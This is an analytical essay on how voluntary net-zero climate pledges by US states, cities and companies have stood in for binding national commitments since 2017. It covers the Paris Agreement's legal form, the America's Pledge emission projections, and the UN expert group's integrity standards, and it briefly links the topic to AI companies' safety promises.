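# Voluntary Net-Zero Pledges in Place of Binding Climate Commitments, and What Their Record Predicts for AI Safety Commitments

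## What climate pledges are and how they came to stand in for binding limits

A voluntary climate pledge is a public promise to cut greenhouse gas emissions that no law requires anyone to make or keep. A binding commitment is one that a treaty, statute or regulator can enforce, or whose breach has legal consequences. Over the past decade, companies, investors, cities, states and regions have made thousands of pledges. In its climate work, the United Nations calls all of these bodies "non-state actors", meaning anything other than a national government. The label is slightly confusing because it groups California, which can pass laws that bind everyone within its borders, with companies such as Microsoft, which have no such power.

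Since June 2017, the United States has been testing whether promises that nobody can enforce can replace binding limits. That month, the federal government announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement, and many American states, cities and companies promised to carry on without the federal government. The companies that train the most capable AI models have since made safety promises that are mostly of the same legal kind, so the climate record is also relevant to AI safety.

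### From Kyoto's targets to the plans of Paris

Binding limits came before pledges. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 developed and post-communist states and the European Union accepted targets that required them to cut emissions to an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The International Court of Justice noted in a 2025 advisory opinion that a state that missed its Kyoto target may have committed an internationally wrongful act. A second round of targets, for only some of these states, covered 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created it entered into force on December 31, 2020, the last day of that period, and governments have not agreed on another round since.

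Kyoto's trouble was that its targets applied to countries that produced only about a quarter of the world's emissions when it took effect, according to *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016). Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement wanted nearly every country to join, and they ended up fighting over how to word its obligations. Each country would write its own plan, called a "nationally determined contribution", and the European Union wanted those plans to bind in some form. A duty to "achieve" them was out of reach because it would have given them the same legal status as Kyoto's targets, which the United States, China and India had already rejected. The EU asked for a duty to "implement" them, and the United States refused that too. It argued that binding force can backfire, because fewer states join or they promise less for fear of falling short. President Obama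 also needed a text that he could accept on his own authority, without asking the Senate to approve new obligations. The last point the conference settled was whether developed countries "shall" or "should" adopt economy-wide targets, and it chose "should".

Bodansky thought research had not settled whether a commitment's legal form changes what states do. He thought transparency and precision might matter as much, and the Paris Agreement is comparatively strong on both. Each country must prepare and communicate a climate plan, submit a more ambitious one every five years, and report regularly on its emissions. The agreement does not require countries to meet the targets in their plans, and it has no enforcement mechanism. It includes net zero as a collective aim, to balance emissions against removals in the second half of the century.

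Lawyers have disagreed about the sentence in which the parties undertake to "pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving their plans' objectives. Bodansky doubted that it obliged any individual country to carry out its plan. Mayer (2018), in *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change*, considered it arguably the treaty's central provision and read it as an obligation of conduct, a duty to make a genuine effort rather than to reach a result. In 2025 the International Court of Justice took a position much closer to Mayer's. It held that the sentence binds each party individually and, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary, that preparing a plan is not enough because its content also matters. On that reading, a government that makes no serious effort is in breach, but one that does everything it reasonably can and still misses its target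 probably is not.

Voluntary pledges drew in far more countries than Kyoto's binding limits had. Between January 2024 and August 2026, governments filed 127 new plans on behalf of 154 parties. But if countries carry out their plans, global emissions will be only about 6 percent below their 2019 level by 2035, according to a UN synthesis that The Tribune reported in *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026).

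The commitment that American states, cities and companies were offering to replace in 2017 was a target the United States had chosen for itself, not a Kyoto-style cap. The target was to cut emissions to 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. The United States also owed the other parties regular reports and, arguably at the time, an honest attempt to meet the target.

### June 2017 and the American coalitions

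President Trump announced on June 1, 2017 that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, but the announcement had no immediate legal effect. The civic group Rise Stronger explained in *What is the Paris Agreement?* that a country could give notice only three years after the treaty took force and then had to wait another year, so the earliest possible exit was November 4, 2020. Federal policy could change at once, however, and responses to the announcement came within days.

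The governors of California, New York and Washington founded the U.S. Climate Alliance, a coalition of states, on the day of the announcement. Within a week it included Puerto Rico and twelve states, two of which had Republican governors. Climate Central estimated that the member states together produced about 18 percent of the country's energy-related carbon emissions (*Trump Ignites Climate Pledges with Paris Withdrawal*, Scientific American).

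A broader group released an open letter on June 5 under the title "We Are Still In". The launch release from We Are Still In (2017) lists 1,219 signatories: 125 cities, 9 states, 902 businesses and investors, and 183 colleges and universities. In America Is All In's *"We Are Still In" Declaration* (2017), they promised to "continue to support climate action to meet the Paris Agreement", but organizers had told prospective signers that the letter did not commit them to any specific action, Scientific American reported. Companies and officials had until 1 p.m. that Monday to fill in an online form. Anne Kelly of Ceres, a business group that helped gather the signatures, defended the letter by pointing out that many of the companies already had emissions targets and that signing so publicly would make it harder to back down.

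By October the list had passed 2,580, according to CleanTechnica's *"We Are Still In" Coalition Of US Non-Federal Leaders Doubles Down*. Businesses and investors had roughly doubled to 1,780, cities and counties stood at 252, and 213 faith organizations had joined. The number of states was still nine. The coalition's own count exceeded 2,600 in April 2018 and eventually 3,800. Its organizers often described its size in terms of people and economic output (120 million Americans at launch). Those figures need some care because a resident of Houston counts toward the total if the mayor signed, whatever share of the city's emissions the mayor can influence.

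America's Pledge was an attempt to quantify what the coalition's signatories had promised. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, at first wanted the coalition to submit a "Societal Nationally Determined Contribution" to the UN, the German broadcaster DW reported in the week of the launch. Christiana Figueres, the UN's former climate chief, replied that the UN had no formal way to recognize one. America's Pledge went ahead as an analytical project, whose staff would add up the promises of states, cities and companies and estimate their effect on national emissions. It scheduled its first report for the UN climate conference in Bonn that November. We Are Still In did not begin asking each signatory for a "U.S. Climate Action Contribution", a statement of what it would do, until 2018.

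The signatures came first, then the counting, then the specific commitments. Angel Hsu, who then ran a data group at Yale, had reason to worry about that order. She and her colleagues had reviewed 29 action plans that signatories announced at a 2014 summit in New York and found that outsiders could track only five.

The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, but President Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Within days, the Alliance's governors wrote to the UN to promise that their states would keep working toward the agreement's goals, as ESG Today reported in *24 U.S. States Commit to Paris Agreement Goals After Trump Exits Accord*. The federal retreat has since gone further than in 2017. In a memorandum of January 7, 2026, Trump directed the United States to leave the UN climate convention itself, the parent treaty of Kyoto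 and Paris, as WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026) records. When the second exit from Paris took effect later that month, the California Governor's Office (2026) put the Alliance at 24 governors, whose states and territories hold about 55 percent of the US population by the U.S. Climate Alliance's figures. America Is All In, a coalition that also admits cities, tribal nations and businesses, now hosts the 2017 letter.

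### Networks that gather pledges and bodies that check them

American signatories were joining a field that already had institutions, and mayors had been organizing the longest. C40 links some of the world's largest cities. Climate Mayors, an American group that the mayor of Los Angeles helped start in 2014, grew from 61 members to 210 in the days after the Paris announcement. The largest network is the Global Covenant of Mayors, which dates from 2016 and has about 14,000 signatories, home to one in seven people worldwide, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). Only 580 of those signatories have a net-zero target with a path for carrying it out, so membership is weak evidence of ambition. States and regions have the Under2 Coalition, which California founded with the German state of Baden-Württemberg and which now has more than 270 member governments. Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign,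 collects net-zero pledges from all kinds of non-state actors.

The most important body for companies is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). A company can commit to developing a target, or it can submit a finished one, which SBTi staff assess against climate science and the Paris goals and validate if it passes. Validation applies only to the target and is not evidence about the company's later emissions. The Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling, in *Företagens klimatmål ökar*, reported that 9,764 companies had validated targets at the end of 2025, and that the total was more than 12,000 including companies with only a commitment. SBTi (2026) put the number with validated targets above 10,000 in January. Just over 2,300 companies had a validated net-zero target, so most of the rest had signed up for nearer-term, smaller cuts.

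### What a target counts

Net zero means cutting emissions as near to zero as possible and balancing the rest with permanent removals from the atmosphere. A company's first difficulty is deciding which emissions to count. EIN Presswire's *Emission Impossible*, a summary of Conference Board research on American companies, describes the three "scopes" usually used to classify them. Scope 1 covers the company's direct emissions, such as those from its own boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product.

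A hypothetical furniture maker emits 100,000 tonnes a year: 10,000 in scope 1, 15,000 in scope 2 and 75,000 in scope 3. It pledges to reach net zero by 2050 and sets an interim target of halving its combined scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030, from 25,000 tonnes to 12,500. It then signs contracts for renewable electricity to cover all its power. Under "market-based" accounting, which follows the contracts, its scope 2 emissions drop to zero. That leaves 10,000 tonnes in the two scopes, so the company meets its interim target early without cutting its scope 1 emissions. Its total footprint falls by 15 percent under this method, but not at all under the "location-based" method, which uses the average emissions of the local grid.

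Suppose the company also buys 10,000 carbon credits, each a tradable claim to one tonne of emissions that somebody avoided or removed somewhere else, and announces that its operations are now "carbon neutral". The boilers still emit 10,000 tonnes. If the credits come from protecting a forest that nobody was going to fell, they lack additionality, meaning that the emissions would have been avoided without the payment. To reach net zero in the full sense, the company would have to cut its emissions across all three scopes to perhaps 10,000 tonnes in total, and pay for the permanent removal of 10,000 tonnes every year after that. Most of the cuts would have to come from scope 3, where fewer companies have made promises. Among the companies of the S&P 500 index, 82 percent disclose scope 3 emissions, but 33 percent have an explicit target to reduce them.

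### How the targets multiplied

The fullest count comes from the Net Zero Tracker, a database run by several research groups. It covers all countries, the states and regions of the 25 largest emitters, cities of more than 500,000 people, and the roughly 2,000 listed companies in the Forbes Global 2000. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) shows that the number of these with net-zero or similar targets rose from 769 in December 2020 to 1,935 in September 2025. In November 2026 the number was 1,926, or 47 percent of the database, the same share as a year earlier, according to *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026).

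| Entities with a net-zero or similar target | December 2020 | September 2025 | November 2026 | Number in database, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 124 | 137 | 137 | 198 |
| States and regions | 73 | 216 | 212 | 722 |
| Cities | 155 | 337 | 331 | 1,185 |
| Companies | 417 | 1,245 | 1,246 | 1,957 |
| Total | 769 | 1,935 | 1,926 | 4,062 |

(The 2025 edition prints 115 cities for 2020, but only 155, the number in the 2026 edition, makes the column add up. The two editions also differ by three on countries in 2020.)

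The corporate wave came later than the American letter. A study by Simon Dietz and Nikolaus Hastreiter, reproduced in klementoninvesting's *About those net zero targets*, found only 70 net-zero targets among some 2,000 large companies at the end of 2019 and more than 1,200 five years later. The tracker's staff link the surge to the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming by the UN's scientific panel on climate change. The wave is not centered in the US either. At the end of 2025, US companies held 943 of SBTi's 9,764 validated targets, fewer than half as many as Japanese companies, according to Cleanfax's *More Companies Committed to Validated Emission Targets*. Net-zero targets as a whole therefore should not be treated as a response to Washington.

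Not every net-zero target is voluntary. The Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit's *Net Zero Scorecard* (2026) lists 39 national targets in law, 59 in policy documents and 16 that are only declarations. Company targets are nearly always voluntary pledges. These counts don't measure how good the targets are.

### Three things a pledge might replace

People who call pledges a substitute for binding limits can mean quite different things. The claim that got the most attention in 2017 was about the amount of emissions cut. Bloomberg suggested that cities, states and companies might be able to deliver the 26 to 28 percent cut on their own. Testing this claim requires comparing what the pledges cut with what the abandoned federal policy would have cut. This makes the additionality problem harder, because emissions that would have fallen anyway do not count. In its own April 2018 account, the coalition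 explained that some states whose governors deny climate change were among the leaders in renewable energy because decarbonization pays. If that is right, some of the cuts by states and companies that did sign would have happened without a signature.

A pledge might also replace the legal obligation itself, which lets somebody hold the maker to its commitment. The 2017 letter created no such obligation, as Figueres's reply to Bloomberg made plain, and a company that drops its target will usually not face court. States, however, can make their targets law. The tracker gives a rough idea of how much of the world economy state targets cover. When the US federal government abandoned its net-zero target, the share of world GDP under such targets fell from 93 to 77 percent, and adding the 19 US states that kept theirs brought it back to 83 percent. But these figures include targets of any kind,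 whether written into statute or only announced by a governor.

Finally, pledges might replace the political pressure for a law. Lance Pierce, whose organization, CDP North America, helped assemble the coalition, told DW that he expected the opposite. He said a policy framework was needed and would follow what companies and local governments were already doing. This is the stepping-stone view, on which voluntary action makes later rules easier to pass. The opposing fear is pre-emption of regulation, in which companies use voluntary action to weaken or prevent a binding rule, or legislators see a long list of signatures and conclude that the problem is already being dealt with.

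A pledge can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. An electric utility that promises to close its coal plants, and does so, has cut its emissions. If its lobbyists then cite the promise to defeat a clean-power bill that would have bound every utility in the state, the pledge has also helped prevent a binding limit, even though the utility's own cuts are real.

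## The case that states, cities and companies can make up for an absent national government

When Michael Bloomberg sent the "We Are Still In" declaration to the UN in June 2017, he said that "the United States can, and will, meet its commitment under the Paris Agreement" (Bloomberg Philanthropies, *Mike Bloomberg Sends Statement to the United Nations*). He was confident that the signatories would cut the country's emissions by 26 percent by 2025, the low end of the Obama administration's target. RMI, an energy nonprofit that helped create the coalition, raised the possibility in *A New Era of U.S. Climate Action* that the US withdrawal could even be a net positive if it spurred everyone else to do substantially more.

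The prediction had some basis. By 2016, US emissions were 12 percent below their 2005 level, nearly halfway to the target, and many of the decisions that affect emissions are outside the president's control. A president can withdraw the country from a treaty, but utilities still decide which power plants to keep open, and cities still set requirements for new buildings.

### What states, cities and companies control

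States can do the most because they can pass laws, such as renewable portfolio standards, which require utilities to get a set share of the electricity they sell from renewable sources. There were 28 of these standards in 2019, counting the District of Columbia's. California and nine other states also had mandates for zero-emission vehicles. America's Pledge (2018), which Bloomberg ran with California's governor, Jerry Brown, projected that those mandates would put 4 million such vehicles on the road by 2025. Cities control zoning, building permits, public transport and waste.

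The state chose to act without a federal order, but once its legislature has passed the law, the utility and the carmaker have to comply. So the most powerful tool in the gap-filling argument is a binding commitment made at a lower level of government.

A big enough buyer can use its purchasing to get something similar to regulation, even though companies can't make rules for anyone else. *Beyond Gridlock* (Vandenbergh and Gilligan, 2015) gives the example of Walmart, which worked with the Environmental Defense Fund toward a goal of cutting 20 million tonnes of emissions from its suppliers around the world. That is almost half of what the US iron and steel industry emits. Walmart exceeded the goal and later set a new one of a billion tonnes by 2030. It has about 10,000 suppliers in China alone, which no American regulator could reach.

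Smaller governments can gain some of the same leverage by working together. At the 2017 Bonn climate conference, an official from British Columbia said that a province of 4.6 million people can't tell car manufacturers to upgrade their vehicles. Partnerships with other governments "open up new conversations," she told Scientific American (*U.S. Cities and States Try to Keep Washington's Climate Promises*, 2017).

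Early adopters may also make it easier for others to follow. States copy policies that have worked elsewhere, and early orders for solar panels or electric cars can bring prices down by giving manufacturers a reason to expand. The price effect is plausible but hard to credit to American pledges, since these are global markets. America's Pledge named Chinese investment as a factor that could push costs below expectations. Its modelers also assumed a path for the cost of solar and wind, so their projections can't show whether the coalition's purchases lowered it.

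The last mechanism is continuity. State programs can keep running through a hostile administration, which lasts four or eight years. America's Pledge expected that a later president who cared about the Paris Agreement would find "supportive and ready partners" in the states and cities. Brookings' *Building an ambitious US climate policy from the bottom up* develops the same idea, with local policies as the base and federal policies filling the gaps.

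### Private governance while legislation is blocked

Michael Vandenbergh, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Jonathan Gilligan, an environmental scientist there, developed a more general theory of what the private sector can do. Congress and the international negotiations were gridlocked and years away from a comprehensive response, so Vandenbergh and Gilligan proposed "private governance" in the meantime, in which companies, advocacy groups, universities, hospitals and households organize emissions cuts among themselves.

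Companies have reasons to cut emissions voluntarily. Using less energy saves money, and investors holding roughly $90 trillion in assets had been pressing large corporations for disclosure. Private programs can also avoid some of the opposition a law would meet, since climate policy divides Americans along party lines. Vandenbergh and Gilligan estimated that private initiatives could cut global emissions by a billion tonnes a year over a decade. For comparison, the United States emitted about 6.6 billion tonnes in 2005, after subtracting what its forests and soils absorbed.

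They did not offer this as a replacement for government, and conceded in Trellis' *Why private actors are taking center stage on climate change* that the climate problem "will not be solved without government responses". Vanderbilt University's *The climate change gap* (2018) describes the strategy as a way to narrow the gap between what countries promised in Paris and what the agreement's goals require. Private programs would buy time, and many could continue alongside a carbon price once a legislature passed one. In *Going Private*, a review of their book *Beyond Politics*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2018) thought they had made a strong case for the potential of private action and agreed that it is a mistake to rely on only one strategy.

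Private programs could deliver the billion tonnes if enough companies and households took part, but participation is voluntary.

### How America's Pledge added up the promises

The University of Maryland and RMI led the work on the September 2018 America's Pledge report, and Bloomberg Philanthropies paid for it. The estimate therefore came from people who wanted the coalition to succeed, although they published their assumptions in some detail.

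The analysts began by surveying all 50 states, the 285 largest cities and any businesses that published usable data. For each sector, such as electricity or vehicles, they projected what would happen if no state or city had a climate policy. They then converted each policy into physical units, such as terawatt-hours of renewable power. A tool called ATHENA, which the World Resources Institute developed for the project, combined these effects state by state and removed the overlaps. The analysts fed the results into GCAM-USA, a model of the whole economy and energy system that the federal government had used for its own long-term climate strategy. GCAM-USA captures interactions that a simple sum would miss, such as an electric car saving less carbon where the power comes from coal.

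US net emissions fell from 6,589 million tonnes in 2005 by 795 million tonnes by 2016. Economic and population growth would add 210 million tonnes by 2025, while existing policies and pledges, together with market forces, would cut 530 million, leaving emissions 17 percent below their 2005 level. Ten further strategies that motivated states, cities and companies could readily adopt would cut another 250 million tonnes, bringing the total reduction to 21 percent. Recruiting more participants and asking more of each would cut a further 240 million, bringing it to 24 percent. The country would still miss the low end of its target by about 100 million tonnes.

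A year later, America's Pledge (2019) extended its projections to 2030 and added a scenario in which the federal government resumed climate action after 2020. The table also includes a separate estimate by NewClimate Institute (2019), a German research group.

| Projected cut in US emissions below 2005 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| America's Pledge, 2018: existing policies and pledges | 17% (12–22) | 20% (13–27) |
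| Same, plus ten further strategies | 21% (16–26) | 26% (18–32) |
| Same, plus broader participation | 24% (20–30) | 32% (23–38) |
| America's Pledge, 2019: existing binding policies | 19% (17–21) | 25% (21–29) |
| Same, with expanded state, city and business action | not given | up to 37% |
| Same, with federal action after 2020 | not given | 49% (46–52) |
| NewClimate Institute, 2019: state, city and business pledges fully implemented | 21–24% | 25–32% |

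The modelers counted different measures in the first row for each year, although the rows look like the same scenario. In 2018 they counted pledges along with laws. According to the technical appendix to America's Pledge (2019), the later version includes only legally binding measures already in operation. It leaves out voluntary corporate commitments, the renewable electricity goals of 144 cities, the promises of 31 utilities and most of the states' economy-wide emissions targets. Yet the projected cut for 2025 rose from 17 to 19 percent, most likely because of new state laws and the worsening finances of coal plants. The 25 percent cut projected for 2030 mostly reflects state law, remaining federal policy and market trends rather than what pledges can achieve.

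The 37 percent scenario is much more speculative. The leading states would have to get 60 percent of their electricity from renewables by 2030, close every coal plant and raise electric vehicles to two-thirds of new car sales. A second group of states would go about half as far, and the rest would do little.

Global estimates are harder still. *Beyond national climate action* (Kuramochi, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) calculates the net effect in 2030 of commitments by individual regions, cities and businesses in ten major economies. Other researchers estimate that large international initiatives could cut emissions by as much as 15 to 18 billion tonnes a year beyond national commitments. That is many times the billion tonnes that Vandenbergh and Gilligan expected from private action. But some of these initiatives include national governments, so the totals don't show what regions, cities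 and companies could do without them.

### A state, a city and a factory

A made-up case shows the overlaps that ATHENA had to remove. A state emits 100 million tonnes a year and pledges to cut 20 percent, or 20 million tonnes, by 2030. A city inside it emits 20 million tonnes and pledges to cut 30 percent, or 6 million. A factory in the city emits 2 million tonnes and pledges to halve that, which saves 1 million. Adding up the three pledges gives a cut of 27 million tonnes, but that total can count the same reductions more than once.

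But the factory is in the city and the city is in the state, so the factory's 1 million tonnes count toward the city's 6 million, which count toward the state's 20 million. If the state does exactly what it promised, emissions fall by 20 million tonnes, and the press release's total of 27 million is 35 percent too high.

The true figure could be slightly better. If the state was relying on a 20 percent cut everywhere, it expected 4 million tonnes from the city. The city's other 2 million tonnes are then additional, and the total is 22 million, provided the rest of the state still delivers its share. But if the state uses a fixed cap with tradable permits, the city's extra cuts free up permits that a refinery elsewhere in the state can buy, allowing it to emit the 2 million tonnes instead.

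America's Pledge handled renewable electricity similarly. A city with a 50 percent goal in a state that already required 40 percent got credit only for the extra 10 percentage points. For energy efficiency, the modelers counted a city's savings as part of the state's if the city's utility had to comply with the state's target, and added them to the state's if the utility was exempt.

The modelers would probably have left the factory out of their calculation. Companies often don't disclose where they cut emissions, so the modelers couldn't tell which state or city pledges those cuts overlapped with, and they included only a few kinds of corporate action. The projections are therefore cautious about what businesses might contribute, but they are also weak evidence that corporate pledges work, even though businesses and investors made up 1,914 of the coalition's roughly 3,000 members in 2018.

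### Baselines and kept promises

Removing the overlaps still leaves the question of additionality, which is whether the cuts would have happened without the pledges. The answer depends on the forecast, and forecasts for coal varied widely. The US Energy Information Administration projected that coal would still supply 23 percent of American electricity in 2030, while other forecasters went as low as 11 percent. Suppose a utility pledges to close a plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year. If the plant would otherwise still be running in 2030, the pledge saves 5 million tonnes that year. If cheap gas and wind would have put the plant out of business by then, the pledge saves nothing, although the plant's actual emissions in 2030 are zero in both cases.

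America's Pledge used a more pessimistic assumption about coal, that plants in competitive markets would close by 2025 if they had lost money in at least five of the years from 2012 to 2017. I think this is a sensible way to forecast the national total, but it makes the coalition's own contribution harder to identify, because market forces account for part of the projected reduction.

The range around each projection is also wide. In the 2018 estimates, the result for existing measures ranged from 12 to 22 percent, depending on assumptions about economic growth, energy prices and the carbon that forests absorb. That ten-point spread is larger than the seven-point gap between existing measures and the most ambitious scenario. NewClimate Institute instead used projected emissions under current national policies as its baseline, and found that fully implemented pledges would cut a further 390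 to 540 million tonnes in 2025. This equals roughly 6 to 8 percent of 2005 emissions, so most of its projected total of 21 to 24 percent did not come from the pledges.

All of these estimates also assume that states, cities and companies do what they promised. The 2018 projection required full compliance with every existing policy and every concrete city and business commitment. If only half of the additional 490 million tonnes of cuts in its two more ambitious scenarios had happened, the headline cut would have been about 21 percent instead of 24 percent. Outsiders would have had trouble noticing the shortfall early, since Angel Hsu's team had been unable to track most of the earlier plans it reviewed.

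The 2018 scenarios also assumed some action by the national government. They kept federal fuel-economy standards through the 2025 model year, along with federal methane standards and tax incentives for wind and solar power, even though the federal government was rolling back climate policy at the time. A projection of what states, cities and companies could do alone would have had to exclude those measures.

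### What the coalition conceded

On November 11, 2017, about five months after Bloomberg's prediction, he and Brown presented their first report at the Bonn conference. Bloomberg promised to uphold America's end of the deal "with or without Washington", but members of the alliance conceded the same day that they could not meet all US commitments without federal support, according to *U.S. cities, states pledge support for climate accord* (Regan, 2017). "We need to do more," Brown said, adding that politicians don't have a magic wand.

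Part of the problem was that most emissions came from outside the coalition. In 2018 its states, cities and counties were home to 53 percent of Americans but produced only 37 percent of the country's greenhouse gases. A large share of the remaining cuts therefore had to come from places whose leaders had not joined.

The claims became more modest after that. NDTV (2018) reported that Paul Bodnar of RMI, a co-author of the 2018 report, told journalists that states, cities and businesses could bring the country "to the brink" of its target. By December 2019, Bloomberg and Brown were presenting local action as the foundation for a national strategy, and their projections show why they wanted one. Federal action added 12 percentage points to the projected emissions cut for 2030, as much as expanding state, city and business efforts did. Reaching net zero by mid-century would require emissions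 to fall by about 4.4 percent a year. After 2025, they would fall by about 2.8 percent a year with expanded local action alone and by 5.2 percent with federal help.

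## The UN expert group's case that pledges need standards and then regulation

By early 2022, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was unwilling to assume, as the American coalition's modelers had, that everyone with a net-zero pledge would keep it. On March 31 he set up a High-Level Expert Group to address a "surplus of confusion and deficit of credibility", a phrase quoted by IISD, a think tank that covers UN negotiations. Higham (2022), in a commentary for the London School of Economics, traced the decision to worries about greenwashing after the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, where fossil fuel lobbyists outnumbered any single delegation.

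Criteria for judging net-zero targets had multiplied along with the targets, and some were much easier to meet than others. Guterres feared this would discredit serious pledgers. He asked the group for definitions, tests of credibility, a way to check progress, and a roadmap for turning all of these into national and international regulation. Regulation was therefore part of the group's assignment from the start.

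Catherine McKenna, Canada's environment minister from 2015 to 2019, chaired the 17-member group (18 according to the United Nations website). Its members included Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of China's central bank; Mary Nichols, a former head of California's air regulator; Helena Viñes Fiestas, a commissioner at Spain's financial markets authority; and Bill Hare, the head of the research institute Climate Analytics. Günther Thallinger, also a member, sat on the board of the insurer Allianz and chaired an alliance of investors with net-zero pledges, so he had a stake in the rules he was helping to write. All the members served as individuals and did not represent their employers.

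The UN High-Level Expert Group held 43 regional and thematic consultations and received 296 written submissions in seven months. It presented its report, *Integrity Matters* (2022), on November 8 at the climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. The members endorsed the report's general thrust but did not claim to agree on every recommendation.

### Why pledges fail

The group thought pledges were failing for several reasons. Some pledgers may have wanted only the good press and never meant to reach their targets. Others may have underestimated the task or understood "net zero" differently. Many more were trying in good faith but did not know exactly what they had to do, or lacked the staff and money to do it.

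The group did not estimate how many pledgers belonged in each category, and outsiders would struggle to tell, because a cynical company and a confused one can issue the same press release. The distinction matters because each category needs a different remedy. A clear definition helps a company that doesn't know whether its customers' emissions count, but it does little for a city in a developing country, where capital for renewable energy can cost up to seven times as much as in a rich country. A company that pledged for the publicity has no reason to adopt a stricter definition unless someone requires it to.

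About a third of the world's largest listed companies had made net-zero commitments, and only half of those showed how the target fitted into their corporate strategy.

### What the recommendations are meant to prevent

Most of the ten recommendations are meant to prevent a particular way of overstating what has been done. The easiest way to do this is to make a promise for 2050 and leave the work to future leaders. The group therefore wanted the leadership to make the pledge publicly and set interim targets every five years, starting with 2025. The targets had to be consistent with halving global emissions between 2020 and 2030 and reaching net-zero carbon dioxide by 2050.

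A company can also choose a flattering measure. Its emissions per unit of product can fall steadily while its total emissions grow, and reporting only scopes 1 and 2 can leave out most of its footprint. The group asked for absolute cuts across all three scopes and allowed intensity targets only as an addition. It also asked companies that lack scope 3 data to explain what estimates they are using.

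A company can also take a shortcut by buying cheap carbon credits, which is usually easier than cutting its own emissions by, for example, replacing a furnace. Under the group's rules, a company may not count credits toward its interim targets. The group encouraged companies that are meeting those targets through their own cuts to buy high-quality credits for the emissions that remain each year.

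The group was strictest on fossil fuels. It argued that existing and planned infrastructure would already use up the remaining carbon budget, so nobody could claim to be net zero while building or investing in new supply. It wanted coal power plants to close by 2030 in the rich countries of the OECD and by 2040 elsewhere, and banks to immediately stop lending to any company planning new coal mines or plants. It also warned against transferring fossil fuel assets to new owners. Selling a coal mine lowers a company's reported emissions even though someone still burns the coal.

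A company can also publish a target without letting it affect any decision. If its board approves a ten-year budget for new gas boilers, investors learn more about its intentions from that budget than from its net-zero page. Companies should therefore publish a transition plan, update it every five years, and show how it lines up with their capital spending and how executive pay depends on the targets.

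The UN expert group also said that companies should not lobby against the climate goals they have pledged to meet. It asked them to disclose their trade associations, press those associations to support climate policy, and be prepared to leave any that refuse.

Finally, the group wanted pledgers to publish annual reports in a standard format and have independent third parties verify their emissions cuts. It also asked the alliances that collect pledges to hear public complaints and to have an open process for removing members who fail, after first trying to get them to comply.

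Two recommendations have less to do with false claims. The group recommends that businesses with large land-use emissions end deforestation in their supply chains by 2025. It also recommends a "new deal" in which development banks and multinational companies take on more of the risk of clean-energy investment in poorer countries. This is its main proposal for pledgers who lack the means to meet their pledges.

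The group distinguished being "net zero aligned" from having "achieved" net zero, two labels that companies often blur. A pledger is aligned if a third party has verified its targets against a 1.5°C pathway, its reporting covers its whole value chain, and it is meeting its interim targets. It has achieved net zero only when independently verified reports show that it has reached its long-term target.

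### A packaging company that says it is on track

A hypothetical packaging manufacturer pledges to reach net zero by 2050. In 2020 it sells 10 million pallets of packaging. Its scope 1 and 2 emissions are 1.2 million tonnes, or 120 kilograms a pallet, and its scope 3 emissions are 4.8 million tonnes. By 2025 it has cut scope 1 and 2 emissions to 90 kilograms a pallet and bought 300,000 carbon credits. It announces that its emissions are down 20 percent and that it is on track for net zero.

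The company did cut emissions per pallet by 25 percent, but it now sells 14 million pallets, so its scope 1 and 2 emissions have risen 5 percent, to 1.26 million tonnes. It gets to 0.96 million tonnes, a 20 percent cut, only by subtracting the credits.

The announcement also leaves out scope 3 emissions. If those grew in line with sales, they are now 6.72 million tonnes, and the company's total has risen 33 percent, from 6 million tonnes to 7.98 million. If the company had been cutting its emissions in a straight line to halve them by 2030, the total would now be 4.5 million tonnes.

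| The group's test | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge by the leadership | The board announced it | Pass |
| Absolute cuts | Reported the net figure after credits; actual emissions rose | Fail |
| All three scopes | Left out scope 3 | Fail |
| No credits toward interim targets | Subtracted 300,000 tonnes | Fail |
| No new fossil fuel supply | Bought a stake in a new gas field | Fail |
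| Pay tied to targets | Pays the chief executive's bonus on sales volume | Fail |
| Lobbying aligned with the pledge | Funds a trade association that opposes a carbon price | Fail |
| Third-party check | Published figures that nobody outside had verified | Fail |

Some of these failures are easy to fix. The company could remove the credits from its calculation in an afternoon and hire a verifier for a modest fee. Selling its stake in the gas field would cost more, and the group would object if the buyer kept drilling. To cut its scope 3 emissions, the company would have to make its packaging from different materials. Better standards can get an honest company to describe itself accurately, but they do not cover the cost of those materials. The company is also under no obligation to take the tests.

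### The "ambition loop" and the case for regulation

McKenna described voluntary action and regulation as parts of an "ambition loop". Companies and cities that act early show policymakers that a measure is workable and lobby for it. Governments then set rules for everyone, which protects the early movers from competitors that don't act and makes it safer for them to go further. Companies help by stating in their transition plans which policies they need, such as a carbon price, and how much more they could cut emissions with those policies in place.

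Her example was Canada, which put a national price on carbon by building on what several provinces had already done, with public support from major companies. She had been the minister responsible, so she knew the case well, but it is not an independent test. The example also does not quite fit corporate pledges, because much of the precedent came from provinces, which can legislate, while the companies' part was to support a law. The group offered no systematic evidence on whether companies' own promises lead to legislation.

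Its argument for regulation does not depend on the loop, though. The group also thought that voluntary checking and enforcement had limits that better rules for pledges could not remove:

- Two-thirds of the largest listed companies had no net-zero pledge, and neither did most privately held companies and state-owned enterprises. A voluntary standard doesn't reach them, and they can undercut companies that spend money on cutting emissions.
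- Much of the information about progress was behind paywalls, unpublished, or in formats that made comparison difficult.
- No international system existed for verifying net-zero pledges. The group was not even sure that existing auditing standards were suitable for the job, and asked for an assessment.
- Few alliances had a clear procedure for removing members who failed. Even where they do, expulsion is the most an alliance can impose, and it hurts only members who value the label.

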